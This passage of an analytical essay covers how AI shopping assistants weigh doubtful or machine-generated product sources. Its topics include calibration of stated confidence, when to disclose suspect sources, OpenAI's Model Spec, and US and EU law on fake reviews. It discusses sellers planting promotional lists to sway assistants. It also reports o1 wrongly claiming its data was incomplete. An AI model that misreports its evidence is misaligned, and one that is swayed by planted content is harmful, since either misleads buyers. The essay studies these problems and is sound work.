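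A model's confidence is a poor guide to how much it remembers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the four models had an average expected calibration error of 0.54 to 0.68 without retrieved text, which was worse than with it. Ravikumar found that models were underconfident about films and very overconfident about toys. Their average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 for every combination of model and catalogue, while the share of recommended items that were actually in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%.

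*The Confidence Dichotomy* seems to show the opposite. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that after a small model learned to search, its average confidence in its wrong answers on one set of questions rose from 88% to 95%. Its accuracy also rose, from 16% to 43%. Searching can therefore improve calibration overall while making the remaining mistakes sound more convincing.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that the confidence of several models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini, depended more on how well known a subject was than on whether the model knew the fact in question. An assistant that relied on memory instead of its sources might confidently recommend a famous brand's new vacuum while knowing nothing about it.

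Training text can contain promotional pages too, so an assistant that answers from memory instead of the web might still be relying on similar planted lists. This is arguably worse, because it can compare the wording of pages it has just opened but can't trace a remembered opinion to its source. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that as synthetic text spreads, generic approximations replace rare facts. Information about a fault in one obscure vacuum could disappear this way.

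If the assistant has no reason to prefer either side of a contradiction, it should still become less confident. If it has a reason, it should give the better source more weight and keep the other in mind.

### Matching words to probabilities

Readers differ in how likely they take "probably" to mean, so an assistant that uses the word instead of a percentage may be misunderstood. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore matches each hedging phrase to a spread of probabilities instead of one number. The spread has an average and a measure of how closely readers agree. Two phrases could both average 70%, for example, but readers might take one of them to mean anything from 50% to 90%.

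They built their list by collecting phrases from three language models. Another model worked each phrase into statements that nobody could verify, and further models estimated how sure each statement sounded. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds and corrects that estimate using past answers known to be right or wrong. It then looks up phrases that fit the corrected estimate, and a model rewrites the answer with them.

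The correction is a standard method called Platt scaling. In terms of odds, it is

corrected odds = e^b × (original odds)^w

where w and b are the numbers that best fit the past answers. If w is 0.5 and b is 0, an answer that sounds 90% sure has odds of 9 to 1, and the corrected odds are the square root of that, 3 to 1. The system would rewrite the answer to sound 75% sure.

In tests with five open models and three sets of questions, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58%. But language models took the place of human readers, so the list reflects how models interpret "probably", and shoppers may interpret it differently. The correction also needs a record of right and wrong answers, which product advice lacks. Without one, a model's own figure deserves limited trust. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence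 can help rank answers but can't serve as a probability until someone has corrected it in this way.

For the vacuum cleaner, "Model A is the best cordless vacuum under $200, and the experts agree" would be a badly calibrated answer, because it expresses near certainty about a claim with a 29% chance of being true. "Model B may suit you, but online information isn't always reliable" avoids the overconfidence but is hardly better, because it would fit almost any product and any probability.

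A well-calibrated answer might be "I'd choose model B, which beat model A in the only laboratory test I found. There's roughly a 70% chance that it's the better vacuum, and a second test could change my mind." This states the test result as fact and limits the doubt to which vacuum is better. The 70% figure depends on the invented odds for model A, so a real assistant without a track record would do better to write "more likely than not" than to give a percentage.

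### Hedging, searching further or abstaining

Instead of only hedging, the assistant could search again, make a narrower claim or decline to recommend anything:

| Option | In the vacuum example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker recommendation | "Model B, but it's fairly close" | The evidence favours one product and a mistake is cheap |
| Further search | Look for a second laboratory test | New evidence could change the choice |
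| Narrower claim | "Model B ran longer in the laboratory" | The facts are solid but the best choice depends on the user |
| No recommendation | "I found nothing I'd rely on to choose between them" | Little evidence remains without the suspect sources, or a mistake would be costly |

A further search is most useful when its result could reverse the recommendation. Suppose the assistant finds a second, independent laboratory test that, like the first, shifts the odds by a factor of six. If it favours model A, the chance that A is better rises from 29% to 71%, and the assistant should switch to recommending A. If it favours model B, the chance that A is better falls to 6%. On average, the second test raises the chance of recommending the better vacuum from 71% to 86%.

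Another honest list would only double or halve the odds for model A, which would raise its chance to 45% or lower it to 17%. The assistant would recommend model B either way, so the search would change its confidence but not its choice. Finding another copy of the four similar lists would not affect its confidence or its choice.

Assistants might fail to search further when they should. In Shah and Ozgur's tests, GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and page visits per question when a false article topped the results and 6.5 otherwise. More searching doesn't always help. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested AI forecasters, found that web search consistently helped with economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful for politics and for science and technology. A search for "model A review" would probably bring up more promotion, so the assistant should look for a specific kind of evidence and stop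 when nothing it is likely to find would change the advice. Asking a second assistant is a weaker check than it seems, because the six models in Sánchez's tests tended to fail on the same questions.

Narrower claims are often easier to defend. The assistant can be nearly certain of what the laboratory measured without knowing which vacuum is best for this buyer. But measurements alone may not help someone who asked which vacuum to buy, so the assistant does better to make a tentative recommendation and support it with the measurements.

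Declining to answer can also leave the user worse off, since they still need a vacuum and may buy the one at the top of the search results. Shah and Ozgur describe a case in which the model o1 reported that its data was incomplete even though several articles contained what it needed. A recommendation with a 70% chance of picking the better product is well worth giving when the product costs $180 and the buyer can return it, but the same odds would be a poor basis for recommending a child's car seat.

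Stated confidence is also a poor basis for deciding when to withhold a recommendation. Ravikumar tried withholding recommendations whose confidence fell below a threshold, and the share of items missing from the catalogue changed by at most 1.65 percentage points, because the models were about as sure of those items as of real ones. Basing the decision on the assistant's evidence would be safer. If it sets aside the four similar lists and still has a laboratory test, it has grounds for a recommendation, but it would have very little if only the shop's own star rating remained.

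## The argument that users should be told

Once an assistant has weighed its sources and settled on a recommendation, it could simply give the recommendation. In the vacuum example, it could suggest model B because of the laboratory test and never mention the four similar lists. The argument for telling the user about such sources has five premises:

1. A user takes product advice to rest on people's experience of the product or on tests.
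2. When the advice rests largely on text that is probably machine-generated, that belief is probably wrong.
3. The assistant can often notice this, and the user can't.
4. An adviser should state a known fact that would change how far a reasonable person relies on the advice.
5. Stating it helps the user at an acceptable cost.

If all five premises are true, the assistant should tell the user. But each premise is true only in some cases, so the argument supports disclosure less often than it first seems to.

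### What users assume about the advice

People learn most of what they know about products from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. A shopper who has never seen model A can learn its run time from an owner and pass that knowledge on to a neighbour. But somebody at the start of the chain must have timed the battery or had another good reason for the claim. If nobody did, the neighbour has only a rumour, even if everyone repeated it honestly.

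Philosophers disagree about when people may trust testimony. David Hume argued in 1748 that people have reason to trust it only because they have found that it usually matches the facts. His grounds for doubt included witnesses who are few or who have an interest in what they claim. Thomas Reid held in 1764 that people may trust what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. On Hume's view, a shopper would need to know how often lists like these turn out to be right, which the shopper doesn't know. On Reid's view, the shopper could trust the lists by default, but their shared wording is a reason to stop, and only the assistant has seen it.

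Citing a source also implies more than it states. Paul Grice pointed out in 1975 that listeners expect a speaker to be as informative as the conversation requires and to have evidence for what they say, and draw conclusions accordingly. If an assistant writes "reviewers consistently rank model A first" and links to a list, readers will conclude that several people judged the vacuum separately. Five pages do rank model A first, so the sentence is defensible, but readers now believe something false. The link also suggests that the assistant found the page good enough to rely on, whereas the same link under the heading "search results" would suggest much less.

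One could object that many users don't assume this. They know that the web is full of advertising and that a chatbot has never tried the products it recommends, so they treat its advice as a starting point. The marketing researcher Liao Chenxi notes in CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* that some consumers expect manipulated content online and don't blindly follow AI recommendations.

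But users who are suspicious of the web in general still don't know whether this answer depends on doubtful pages. Most respondents in Bazaarvoice's survey did not consider reviews written with AI authentic, which suggests that people still expect reviews to come from people. The survey did not cover what people assume about a chatbot's advice, so the first premise is plausible but not established. It is also weaker for some questions. Someone who asks how much model A weighs probably expects the assistant to have copied the figure from a specification sheet.

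### When that assumption is wrong

The second premise relies on two inferences. The first is that a text that looks machine-generated was written by a machine, and the second is that such a text isn't based on anyone's experience or testing of the product. The second inference is uncertain because honest buyers use chatbots to polish their reviews, and a machine can summarise a real test.

Using the earlier figures for web pages, a flagged page has a 93% chance of being machine-generated. Suppose that 70% of machine-generated "best vacuums" lists have no testing or ownership behind them. The chance that a flagged list is both machine-generated and has nothing behind it is 0.93 × 0.70, or 65%. For a single buyer review, where a flag may be right only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 21%, and 70% is probably too high for reviews. The 70% is invented, but the premise looks reasonable for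 lists and poor for individual reviews.

The premise also requires the advice to rest largely on the doubtful text. An assistant that recommends model B because of the laboratory test doesn't meet this condition, since the doubtful lists all favour model A. The user correctly believes that a test supports the advice.

Users can also be wrong about what advice is based on when none of the sources are machine-generated. For *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE asked two chatbots where their recommendations came from. ChatGPT's answer listed manufacturers, social media, forums and some commercial comparison sites among its sources. Meta AI's answer indicated that it relied only on retailers' websites for bassinets and portable cots. These answers may be inaccurate, but if they were roughly right, a parent who assumed that the cot recommendations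 were based on testing was mistaken.

### What the assistant can notice

The third premise is well supported as it applies to users. People do little better than chance at recognising machine-generated reviews, see only a few of the pages the assistant consulted, and rarely open those.

It is more doubtful whether the assistant can notice enough. Detectors make mistakes, especially on short texts, and the reasons language models give for their verdicts may be rationalisations. If an assistant wrongly tells thousands of shoppers that a website publishes machine-generated lists, it does far more damage than one reader's private suspicion would, and the website has no chance to answer. On this view, an assistant should not mention a suspicion it can't prove.

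However, an assistant that gives the lists less weight has already acted on its suspicion. If the suspicion is strong enough to change which vacuum the user buys, it seems strong enough to mention, as long as the assistant says how uncertain it is. This reply is good but incomplete, because an accusation can require more evidence than a private decision, just as an employer needs less proof to reject an applicant than to call the applicant a liar.

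The assistant can avoid most of the problem by reporting what it observed instead of who it thinks wrote the pages. For example, it could say, "Four of the five lists share whole sentences, and none gives any measurements." That statement is true or false regardless of who wrote the lists, and the user can check it in a minute.

Missed cases are harder to deal with because a user who has seen a few warnings could reasonably take silence to mean that the sources are sound. Current assistants can spot crude copies, but separately written pages that agree with one another fooled many of the models in earlier tests. An assistant that gives these warnings therefore has to avoid implying that it catches every case.

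### What an adviser owes the user

The fourth premise fits how people ordinarily think about advice. Someone who recommends a plumber should mention that the plumber is a cousin, even if the recommendation is sincere, because knowing this would change how the listener relies on it.

The doubtful lists can change a user's confidence by an amount that few people would call unimportant. Suppose the vacuum example had no laboratory test, buyer reviews or forum. The fifth list doubles the odds for model A. If the assistant thinks the other four lists are equally likely to have been planted by the seller or to repeat one honest writer, together they multiply the odds by 1.25. The result is 2.5 to 1, or a 71% chance that model A is better. A user who believed that five people had compared the vacuums independently would arrive at 32 to 1, or 97%.

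But an assistant could state the right confidence without explaining the reasons for it. If it writes that model A is "probably" better, and "probably" is accurate, that word already reflects the doubt about the lists.

The assistant's estimate of 71% is enough for a user who will read nothing else. But a user who then finds one of the four lists through a search engine may mistake it for a further opinion, double the odds again to 5 to 1, and become 83% sure without having learned anything new. To combine advice with other evidence, people need to know what the advice already includes. Likewise, a user who hears that the lists are doubtful may lower the 71% further, unless the assistant adds that it has already allowed for the problem.

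Another objection is that good advisers filter out bad sources instead of warning people about them. A librarian who recommends a gardening book doesn't list the twenty bad ones on the shelf. People consult an assistant so that they don't have to sort through rubbish, and telling them about it gives them back some of that work.

This is right whenever the filtering works and good evidence remains. The fourth premise covers only facts that would change how much a reasonable person relies on the advice, and the fact that a source was discarded rarely would. But if the librarian had only bad books, recommending the least bad one without comment would be misleading. Likewise, when an assistant has little evidence left after setting aside the doubtful pages, the user needs to know how little evidence supports the advice.

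### Why a machine may warn about machines

The assistant's own answer is also machine-generated, so a user who is content to let one language model summarise the evidence may seem to have little reason to worry that another wrote part of it. The summary may even influence what people buy more than the machine-written evidence does.

Alessa and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, had 70 people read either original product reviews or chatbots' summaries of them, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. Participants who read summaries of positive reviews said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for those who read the originals.

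The study was small and measured stated intentions rather than actual purchases. It also compared the AI summaries with full reviews rather than with summaries by people, so brevity alone could explain part of the gap. The study did not test machine-generated sources, but it does suggest that an assistant can strongly affect a purchase just by rewriting honest material.

Still, people who open a chatbot know that a machine wrote the answer, but not which sources it used. A machine translation of an eyewitness's statement loses some nuance, but it still depends on an eyewitness and can't replace one. The objection does show that machine authorship can't be the whole reason for a warning, because then every answer from an assistant would need the same warning.

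A more fundamental objection is that buyers need reliable sources, and a warning about machine origin would flag some reliable sources while missing paid human reviewers. On this view, the assistant should disclose how reliable its sources are rather than who or what wrote them.

The only substantial objection to this is that a source's origin is sometimes part of the evidence, as when a list claims tests but gives no measurements. If the assistant explains why it doubts such a list, the user can better judge those doubts. Some shoppers may also care about authenticity for its own sake, much as some people want to know whether a picture is a print, and the assistant can answer them when they ask.

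The most important fact to disclose is therefore something like "I found no sign that anyone behind these lists tested model A." The argument's second and fourth premises are easier to defend when they are about testing, because they no longer depend on a guess about who or what wrote the lists.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to mislead users. It counted deliberately withholding information that "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" as lying by omission. Models should also be forthright about "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". This is close to the fourth premise. The rule on lying by omission applies only to what the model has noticed, since a model can't deliberately withhold a fact it has missed.

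OpenAI's rule of thumb was that models should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake would have serious consequences. One phrase it suggested was "If my sources are correct". OpenAI also asked models not to put numbers on their uncertainty unless a user or developer requests them, so an assistant that followed the document would say that it thinks model B is better, but not that it is 70% sure.

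Other passages favour silence. OpenAI warned against excessive hedging and disclaimers, which users may find condescending, and told models to leave out inessential details that they are unsure of. The document contains no example about doubtful reviews, but two examples about suspicious web pages come close:

- A user asks the assistant to follow security instructions on a company's internal website, and the page turns out to contain dangerous changes. The recommended response describes the problem and asks the user to confirm before anything happens.
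- While answering a tax question, the assistant finds a page that asks for the user's social security number. The recommended response looks for better sources, answers from official guidance and does not mention the page.

Both examples concern harmful instructions rather than weak evidence, but they fit the distinction between advice that rests on a doubtful source and advice that doesn't. The first user had asked the assistant to rely on the page, so problems with the page mattered. In the second case, the assistant could use another source and didn't need to discuss the page.

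OpenAI also forbade its models to pursue revenue for the company as a goal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this as a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The commitment matters for product advice because an assistant that gives some sources less weight without telling users could also favour products that earn its developer money in the same way.

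Honesty was a default in the 2025 version, so explicit instructions could override it. In one example, a business tells its chatbot to hide which model it runs on, and the recommended response complies. A shop that builds an assistant on OpenAI's technology could presumably instruct it not to discuss doubtful reviews of the shop's products. OpenAI noted that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies, but those policies apply to the shop, and the model would not enforce them during the conversation.

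The document has since changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records a larger revision on October 29, 2026, which changed some defaults, retired most of the detailed style guidance, and reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. The warning against excessive disclaimers was part of that style guidance in 2025 and may no longer apply.

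Rules of this kind describe a target, and OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its models did not yet fully meet it. Other developer statements are less specific about disclosure. OpenAI says its shopping mode prefers trusted sites, and Google tells website owners that inauthentic mentions help less than they might seem to, but neither statement covers what users should be told about less trusted sources. When CHOICE asked Meta about its chatbot's recommendations, Meta only pointed to its disclaimer that the chatbot makes mistakes.

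### What telling users gains and costs

The fifth premise depends partly on how people react to warnings and partly on how much they lose by following a bad recommendation. In October 2024, for example, CHOICE asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Meta AI for five good products in several household categories, and compared the suggestions with its own test results. ChatGPT "highly recommended" a Samsung robot vacuum that sold for 1,699 Australian dollars. In CHOICE's tests, the vacuum scored 25% for removing pet hair from carpet, the equal second-worst result, and 33% for cleaning carpets. Cheaper models did better on both.

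Meta AI recommended a Stokke bassinet and a Kmart portable cot whose mattresses CHOICE considered soft enough to pose a suffocation risk. Both companies disputed CHOICE's assessment. Stokke had an accredited laboratory retest the mattress, which passed, and Kmart provided reports from other laboratories that its products met safety standards.

These cases don't show how often chatbots give bad advice. CHOICE picked out five of the most dubious suggestions, acknowledged that the chatbots sometimes found good products, and presented its own reviews as the more reliable alternative. The answers are two years old, and nothing indicates that machine-generated sources caused the bad advice. But the cases do show how much the stakes differ between products. When an assistant recommends a cot, even a modest doubt about its sources is worth mentioning.

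Each warning takes some of the user's attention, and developers have reason to keep answers short. In March 2026, OpenAI updated one of ChatGPT's models to give fewer unnecessary caveats, and said the changes were a response to user feedback.

A rule that required a warning about every machine-generated source would also make warnings nearly universal. If 16% of pages are machine-generated, as in the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, and an assistant consults 26 pages, the chance that at least one is machine-generated is

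1 − 0.84²⁶ ≈ 99%.

Even with three cited pages, the chance is 41%. The calculation treats the pages as unrelated and uses figures from questions about other subjects, but the conclusion hardly depends on those figures. Users would learn little about a particular answer from a warning attached to 99% of answers, so the assistant should warn them only when the doubtful sources affect the advice.

### Honest sellers and dishonest ones

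Telling users can also harm people outside the conversation. If the assistant reports that four lists praising the model A vacuum look planted, many users will conclude that its maker planted them, and perhaps that the vacuum is bad. Yet the lists could come from a website that earns commission on every sale and has no connection to the maker. This mistake does the most harm to an honest company with a new product, because it has few genuine reviews to counter the suspicion.

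If a warning about the lists put buyers off model A, a competitor could publish clumsy machine-generated praise of model A to trigger that warning.

The best reply is that the assistant can separate what it says about the lists from its verdict on the vacuum. It can explain that the lists provide little evidence either way, then report what it found in the other sources. Users may still draw unfair conclusions. But sellers have no right to a recommendation based on worthless praise, and an assistant that silently discounts the lists can hurt an honest seller just as much, without the seller or anyone else finding out.

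Disclosure also affects whether sellers plant such pages. CUHK Business School describes a mathematical model of this by Liao, Tony Ke and Xu Xiaoyan. In the model, a firm sells a product of high or low quality, and buyers can't directly observe which. A good product attracts genuine praise, but the maker of a poor one gets little and has to plant favourable content. An AI system treats both genuine and planted content as evidence and recommends the product if there is enough. Buyers then check other sources before they decide. If they discover that the content was planted, they think less of the product, whatever its true quality.

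The results depend on the quality of the worse product. If it is very bad, planted content harms consumers, and good firms that plant content risk being mistaken for bad ones. If the worse product is only mediocre, planted content can help, because it brings more products to buyers' attention, including good ones that few people have written about. Liao and colleagues therefore warn that a complete ban could backfire.

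In this model, planted content means promotional material aimed at AI systems, whoever wrote it, but not fabricated claims such as fake reviews. The model also doesn't include an assistant that warns its users. But if a warning makes planted content more likely to be discovered, it should strengthen the penalty the model describes. This would help most with products that can be very bad, such as cots, and less with cheap vacuums.

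A hypothetical example shows how warning users about planted lists differs from giving the lists less weight. Suppose a seller earns $40 per vacuum and pays $3,000 for planted lists, which bring 200 extra sales through assistants that trust them. The seller gains $8,000, or $5,000 after paying for the lists. If the assistants still recommend the vacuum but add a warning, and half of those 200 buyers decide not to buy it, the seller still gains $1,000. If the assistants give the lists no weight, the seller gets no extra sales and loses $3,000, even if no user ever hears about the lists.

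An assistant that reliably gives planted lists little weight already makes planting them unprofitable, so deterrence alone is a weak argument for telling users. A warning adds a further penalty if it also puts off people who would have bought the vacuum anyway. Deterrence is a better argument when the assistant can't be sure enough to ignore the lists completely.

Developers may have little commercial reason to add the penalty. In the model, buyers who discover planted content blame the product and not the assistant, because they used the assistant only to find options. The developer therefore loses nothing by staying quiet. But the model assumes that people check before they buy, and those who buy straight from the assistant's answer might blame the assistant instead.

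### Four policies compared

An assistant could follow one of four policies. The table shows what each would produce in the vacuum example, with the laboratory test and without it:

| Policy | Answer with the laboratory test | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure: discount doubtful sources and always mention them | Model B, because of the test; four lists for model A look copied and got little weight | Model A, tentatively; most of the support comes from lists that look copied |
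| Disclosure on request: discount them and explain if the user asks | Model B, because of the test | Model A, tentatively; the reason only if the user asks |
| Silent discounting: discount them and never mention it | Model B, because of the test | Model A, tentatively, with no reason given |
| No adjustment: treat every page as a separate opinion | Model A, "which reviewers agree is the best" | The same |

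Making no adjustment is clearly the worst option, because it gives the user the wrong vacuum in one case and false confidence in both. Counting four copies as four opinions is a judgement, so an assistant that does this isn't neutrally reporting the web and letting users judge. Users can't correct that judgement because they don't see the copies. Adding a warning to unadjusted advice would be only slightly better, because users would know that something was wrong with the evidence but would still have to work out which vacuum to buy.

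With the laboratory test, the other three policies lead to the same purchase, and the case for silent discounting is strongest here because it uses the fewest words. Its main weakness is that nobody can check it. If the assistant wrongly dismisses an honest brand, as strict filters often did in the tests by Luo and Chen, neither the user nor the brand will know. The user also cannot tell careful discounting from favouritism. OpenAI's commitment to put users before revenue is easier to believe if someone can ask why an answer left out a product.

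Disclosure on request partly solves this. It keeps the answer short and lets a curious user, a journalist or an aggrieved seller find out what happened. However, people rarely ask about a problem they have no reason to suspect, so it does little for a user who has no laboratory test and reads only that model A is probably better. It also requires the assistant to record which sources it discounted and why, because an explanation invented afterwards would be no more dependable than the chatbots' descriptions of their sources in CHOICE's test.

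Full disclosure helps that user most, but it would put a warning on almost every answer. The 2025 Model Spec suggests a compromise when details would overwhelm the user: give the key points first and offer more detail on request. For product advice, the assistant would always discount doubtful sources and keep a record. It would mention them without being asked if its advice still rested on them, or if few other sources remained after it set them aside. In the original example, it would recommend model B and explain the lists only if the user asked why the rest of the web seemed to prefer model A.

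## What consumer law requires of reviews, platforms and assistants

American, European and British laws contain detailed rules on fake reviews, but none expressly requires an assistant to tell users that its advice rests on machine-generated sources. The general bans on misleading consumers might require it in some cases, although no court or regulator appears to have applied them this way.

Three other duties are easily mistaken for such a requirement:

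| Duty | Who usually has it | What it means for reviews of model A |
|---|---|---|
| Not to write or buy fake reviews | The seller and anyone it pays | The seller may not invent owners, with or without a chatbot |
| To mark machine-generated text | The company that provides the language model | A chatbot's text carries a hidden mark, even if an honest owner asked for it |
| To tell readers how reviews were checked | The shop or review site | The shop states whether it confirms that reviewers bought or used the vacuum |

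A review written by a paid stranger is fake, but it needs no AI label because a person wrote it. A shop that says it doesn't check reviews has met its duty to tell readers how it checks them, even if half of them are fake. An assistant could still present four copied lists as four independent opinions when everyone involved has met all three duties, on fake reviews, AI labels and disclosure of review checks.

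### The American rule on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on October 21, 2024. It forbids businesses to write, create or sell reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. It also forbids a business to buy such reviews of its own products if it knew or should have known that they were false.

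The rule binds anyone who sells products or services, including advertising agencies and brokers of fake reviews. Ordinary consumers can't be liable for what they write, according to staff guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, and private individuals can't sue under the rule. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (Arnold & Porter, 2026), but only if the business knew it was breaking the rule or the circumstances made this obvious.

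The text of the FTC's rule doesn't mention AI. The agency first proposed to ban any review by someone who "does not exist", but this might have outlawed satire and virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters that advertise products. The final version therefore applies only to material misrepresentations, whether a person or a machine wrote them. An owner can use a chatbot to polish an honest review, but a seller who uses one to invent owners breaks the rule. The rule covers only false accounts of experience with a product, so it doesn't apply to someone who used the product and pretends to like it.

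In the vacuum example, the 400 buyer reviews are "consumer reviews" because the shop's page exists partly to collect and display them. The forum thread is not a consumer review, and the FTC gives Reddit as an example of a site whose ordinary comments don't count. The five lists don't count either, because no consumer submitted them to a review site.

A separate provision forbids a business from presenting a website it controls as an independent source of reviews that cover its own products. It would apply if the maker of model A secretly ran the four similar lists, but not if an unrelated publisher ran them to earn commission. The general ban on deception might still apply to that publisher.

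A shop that only hosts reviews has no duty under the rule to check them, even if it invites customers to write them and averages their star ratings. One member of the public suggested requiring websites to warn readers that some reviews might not come from genuine customers. The FTC considered such duties for platforms beyond the scope of the rule and declined to add them, but it said platforms still bear significant responsibility for fighting fake reviews.

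The rule's only disclosure duties concern company insiders, such as a manager who reviews the company's own product. Readers must be able to see the disclosure without clicking a link or hovering over an icon. If a similar standard ever applied to assistants, a note hidden behind a "Sources" button would not meet it.

### Whether American law reaches an assistant's summary

The rule arguably covers assistants. A developer that sells subscriptions is a business, and the assistant writes its own summary of what buyers think. If the assistant made up an owner's experience with a product's battery, it would be creating a false account of that product.

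But a summary isn't usually presented as one consumer's evaluation, and no consumer submits it to a review site. The provisions on buying reviews and spreading testimonials concern a business's own products, and the developer doesn't sell vacuum cleaners. The rule therefore probably doesn't apply to ordinary summaries.

The FTC Act's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices is broader. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Writing that "reviewers agree" on model A arguably meets that test if the assistant has noticed that four lists share whole sentences.

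An assistant that says nothing about the origin of its sources is harder to challenge under consumer law. The FTC has traditionally treated leaving out a useful fact as deceptive only when the omission makes something else misleading. An assistant that recommends model B because of the laboratory test, without mentioning the lists, has said nothing misleading. It is less clear whether a recommendation of model A based mostly on the copied lists is misleading, because users may think it reflects several people's independent judgement.

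Adding a warning might not be enough to fix a misleading answer. Some commenters wanted the FTC to let sellers pay for positive reviews as long as the reviews disclosed the payment. The agency refused, partly because shoppers who look only at the average star rating would never see the disclosure. It also argued that disclosure can't make up for a review being false. An assistant that counted four copies of one opinion as four opinions, then added a caveat, would have a similar problem.

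So far, the FTC has enforced the rule cautiously. On December 22, 2025, it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. Inside Privacy describes the letters as the agency's first public enforcement action under the rule. They were not formal findings that the companies had broken it.

### What became of the Rytr case

On the same day, the FTC vacated its order against Rytr, the agency's best-known action on machine-generated reviews, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). Rytr sells an AI writing service that could generate reviews. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had entered, so they would almost certainly be false for anyone who published them. Rytr settled, and the December 2024 order banned it from offering any AI service for generating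 reviews.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cancelled the ban a year later. The original complaint had accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive. The new order recognises three situations in which a company can be liable for this, and found that the complaint fitted none of them:

- The company supplies deceptive marketing material. Rytr's customers might have used its tool to create some, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr had created any itself.
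- The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's tool had honest uses, such as writing a first draft that the customer could edit.
- The company knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive. Some customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them.

The complaint had also called the service unfair. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The FTC now concluded that the complaint showed neither a likely injury nor a lack of benefits.

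Politics contributed to the reversal. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the agency to review orders that burden AI innovation. The agency's chairman was now Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original decision, arguing that the case against Rytr would apply equally to makers of pencils and printers.

The developer of a browsing assistant could claim the same leniency because an assistant also has honest uses, but an assistant advises consumers directly, whereas Rytr gave text to customers who decided whether to publish it. If the assistant has already detected that four lists are copies, its developer would also find it harder to claim it didn't know. The order includes a promise to hold accountable those who use AI to deceive consumers.

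### The European duty to explain how reviews are checked

Since May 2022, the European Union has required businesses that give consumers access to reviews to say whether and how they ensure that the reviews come from people who bought or used the product. This duty is part of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading consumers. The directive also bans businesses from commissioning false reviews, misrepresenting reviews to promote products, and claiming that reviews come from real buyers without taking reasonable steps to check.

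It is unclear whether an assistant gives "access" to reviews when it summarises them. Some shoppers will see buyers' reviews only in ChatGPT's summary, so if the duty applied only to the original shop, they would not see the shop's explanation of how it checks reviews. But the duty concerns how a business ensures that "published reviews" are genuine, which fits a shop that collects and displays reviews better than an assistant that paraphrases them.

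The answer may matter little, because the duty is easy to meet. A business that checks nothing can comply by saying so, and OpenAI already states that it does not verify the reviews. A user would learn nothing about model A from such a general statement. The statement also concerns whether reviewers used the product, not who or what wrote the text, and it wouldn't cover "best vacuums" lists, which are not consumer reviews.

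### Misleading omissions

The directive's ban on misleading omissions is more relevant to disclosure. A business breaks it by leaving out information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Courts must allow for the limits of the medium, such as the space available. The EU's Court of Justice interprets "decision" broadly enough to include entering a shop, so following a link to an online shop might also count.

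If the laboratory test supports the advice, learning about the four similar lists is unlikely to change what the user buys. Without the test, a user who knew the advice rested mostly on those lists might keep looking or buy something else, so the omission could well be material. The law would then require disclosure in roughly the cases where the advice still rests on doubtful sources, and the moral argument for disclosure is also strongest in those cases.

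The main objection is that the directive covers only commercial practices, which must be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. A free German newspaper had printed sponsored articles without labelling them as advertisements. In 2013, the Court of Justice held that the directive did not apply to the newspaper's publisher, because the articles promoted other companies' products and not the newspaper. An assistant's developer could argue that it, too, only publishes information about other companies' vacuums.

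A user could reply that the advice is the developer's own product, particularly if the user pays for a subscription. The connection would be closer if the developer earned a commission when the user bought model A. The newspaper case is therefore a good defence for a developer with no stake in the sale, but a weaker one for a developer that profits from the recommendation.

### Marks on machine-generated text

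The EU's AI Act requires providers of text-generating systems to mark the output in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, but a deal that EU negotiators reached in May 2026 gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply.

Systems don't have to mark text when they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote. A chatbot that corrects the spelling in an owner's review can leave it unmarked, but one that writes a review from a few notes probably can't. Under the Act, the owner's honesty doesn't affect whether the text must be marked.

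Shoppers can't read a hidden mark in machine-generated text, and the EU AI Act requires a visible disclosure only when someone publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, the publisher can omit the disclosure if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A "best vacuums" list probably isn't a matter of public interest, but an article about batteries that catch fire might be.

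Assistants fall under the Act as producers of text. Their answers must carry the hidden mark, and users must know that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. But the Act doesn't require an assistant to look for marks in the pages it reads, or to tell the user about any it finds. The Act places its marking and disclosure duties on those who generate or publish the text, and extending them to every reader would require new legislation. One could argue that marks are of little use if the software most likely to read them doesn't report them.

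### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

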